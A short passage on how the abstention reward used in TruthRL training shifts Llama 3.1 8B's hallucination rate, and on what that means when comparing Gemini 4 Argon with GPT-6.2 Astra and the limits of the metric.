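Changing one number in the training reward can also change the hallucination rate substantially. By Artificial Analysis's definition, Llama 3.1 8B's rate in the TruthRL experiments was 64% when the reward for abstaining was −0.5 and 32% when it was +0.5. That difference is more than half the gap between the rates of Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra. Gemini 4 Argon may have been more strongly encouraged to decline to answer, but its score isn't enough to tell whether that encouragement came from training, instructions in the prompt or something else.

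The rate also treats each question as a whole, so it doesn't measure accuracy within long answers, the main aim of FAIR's training methods.
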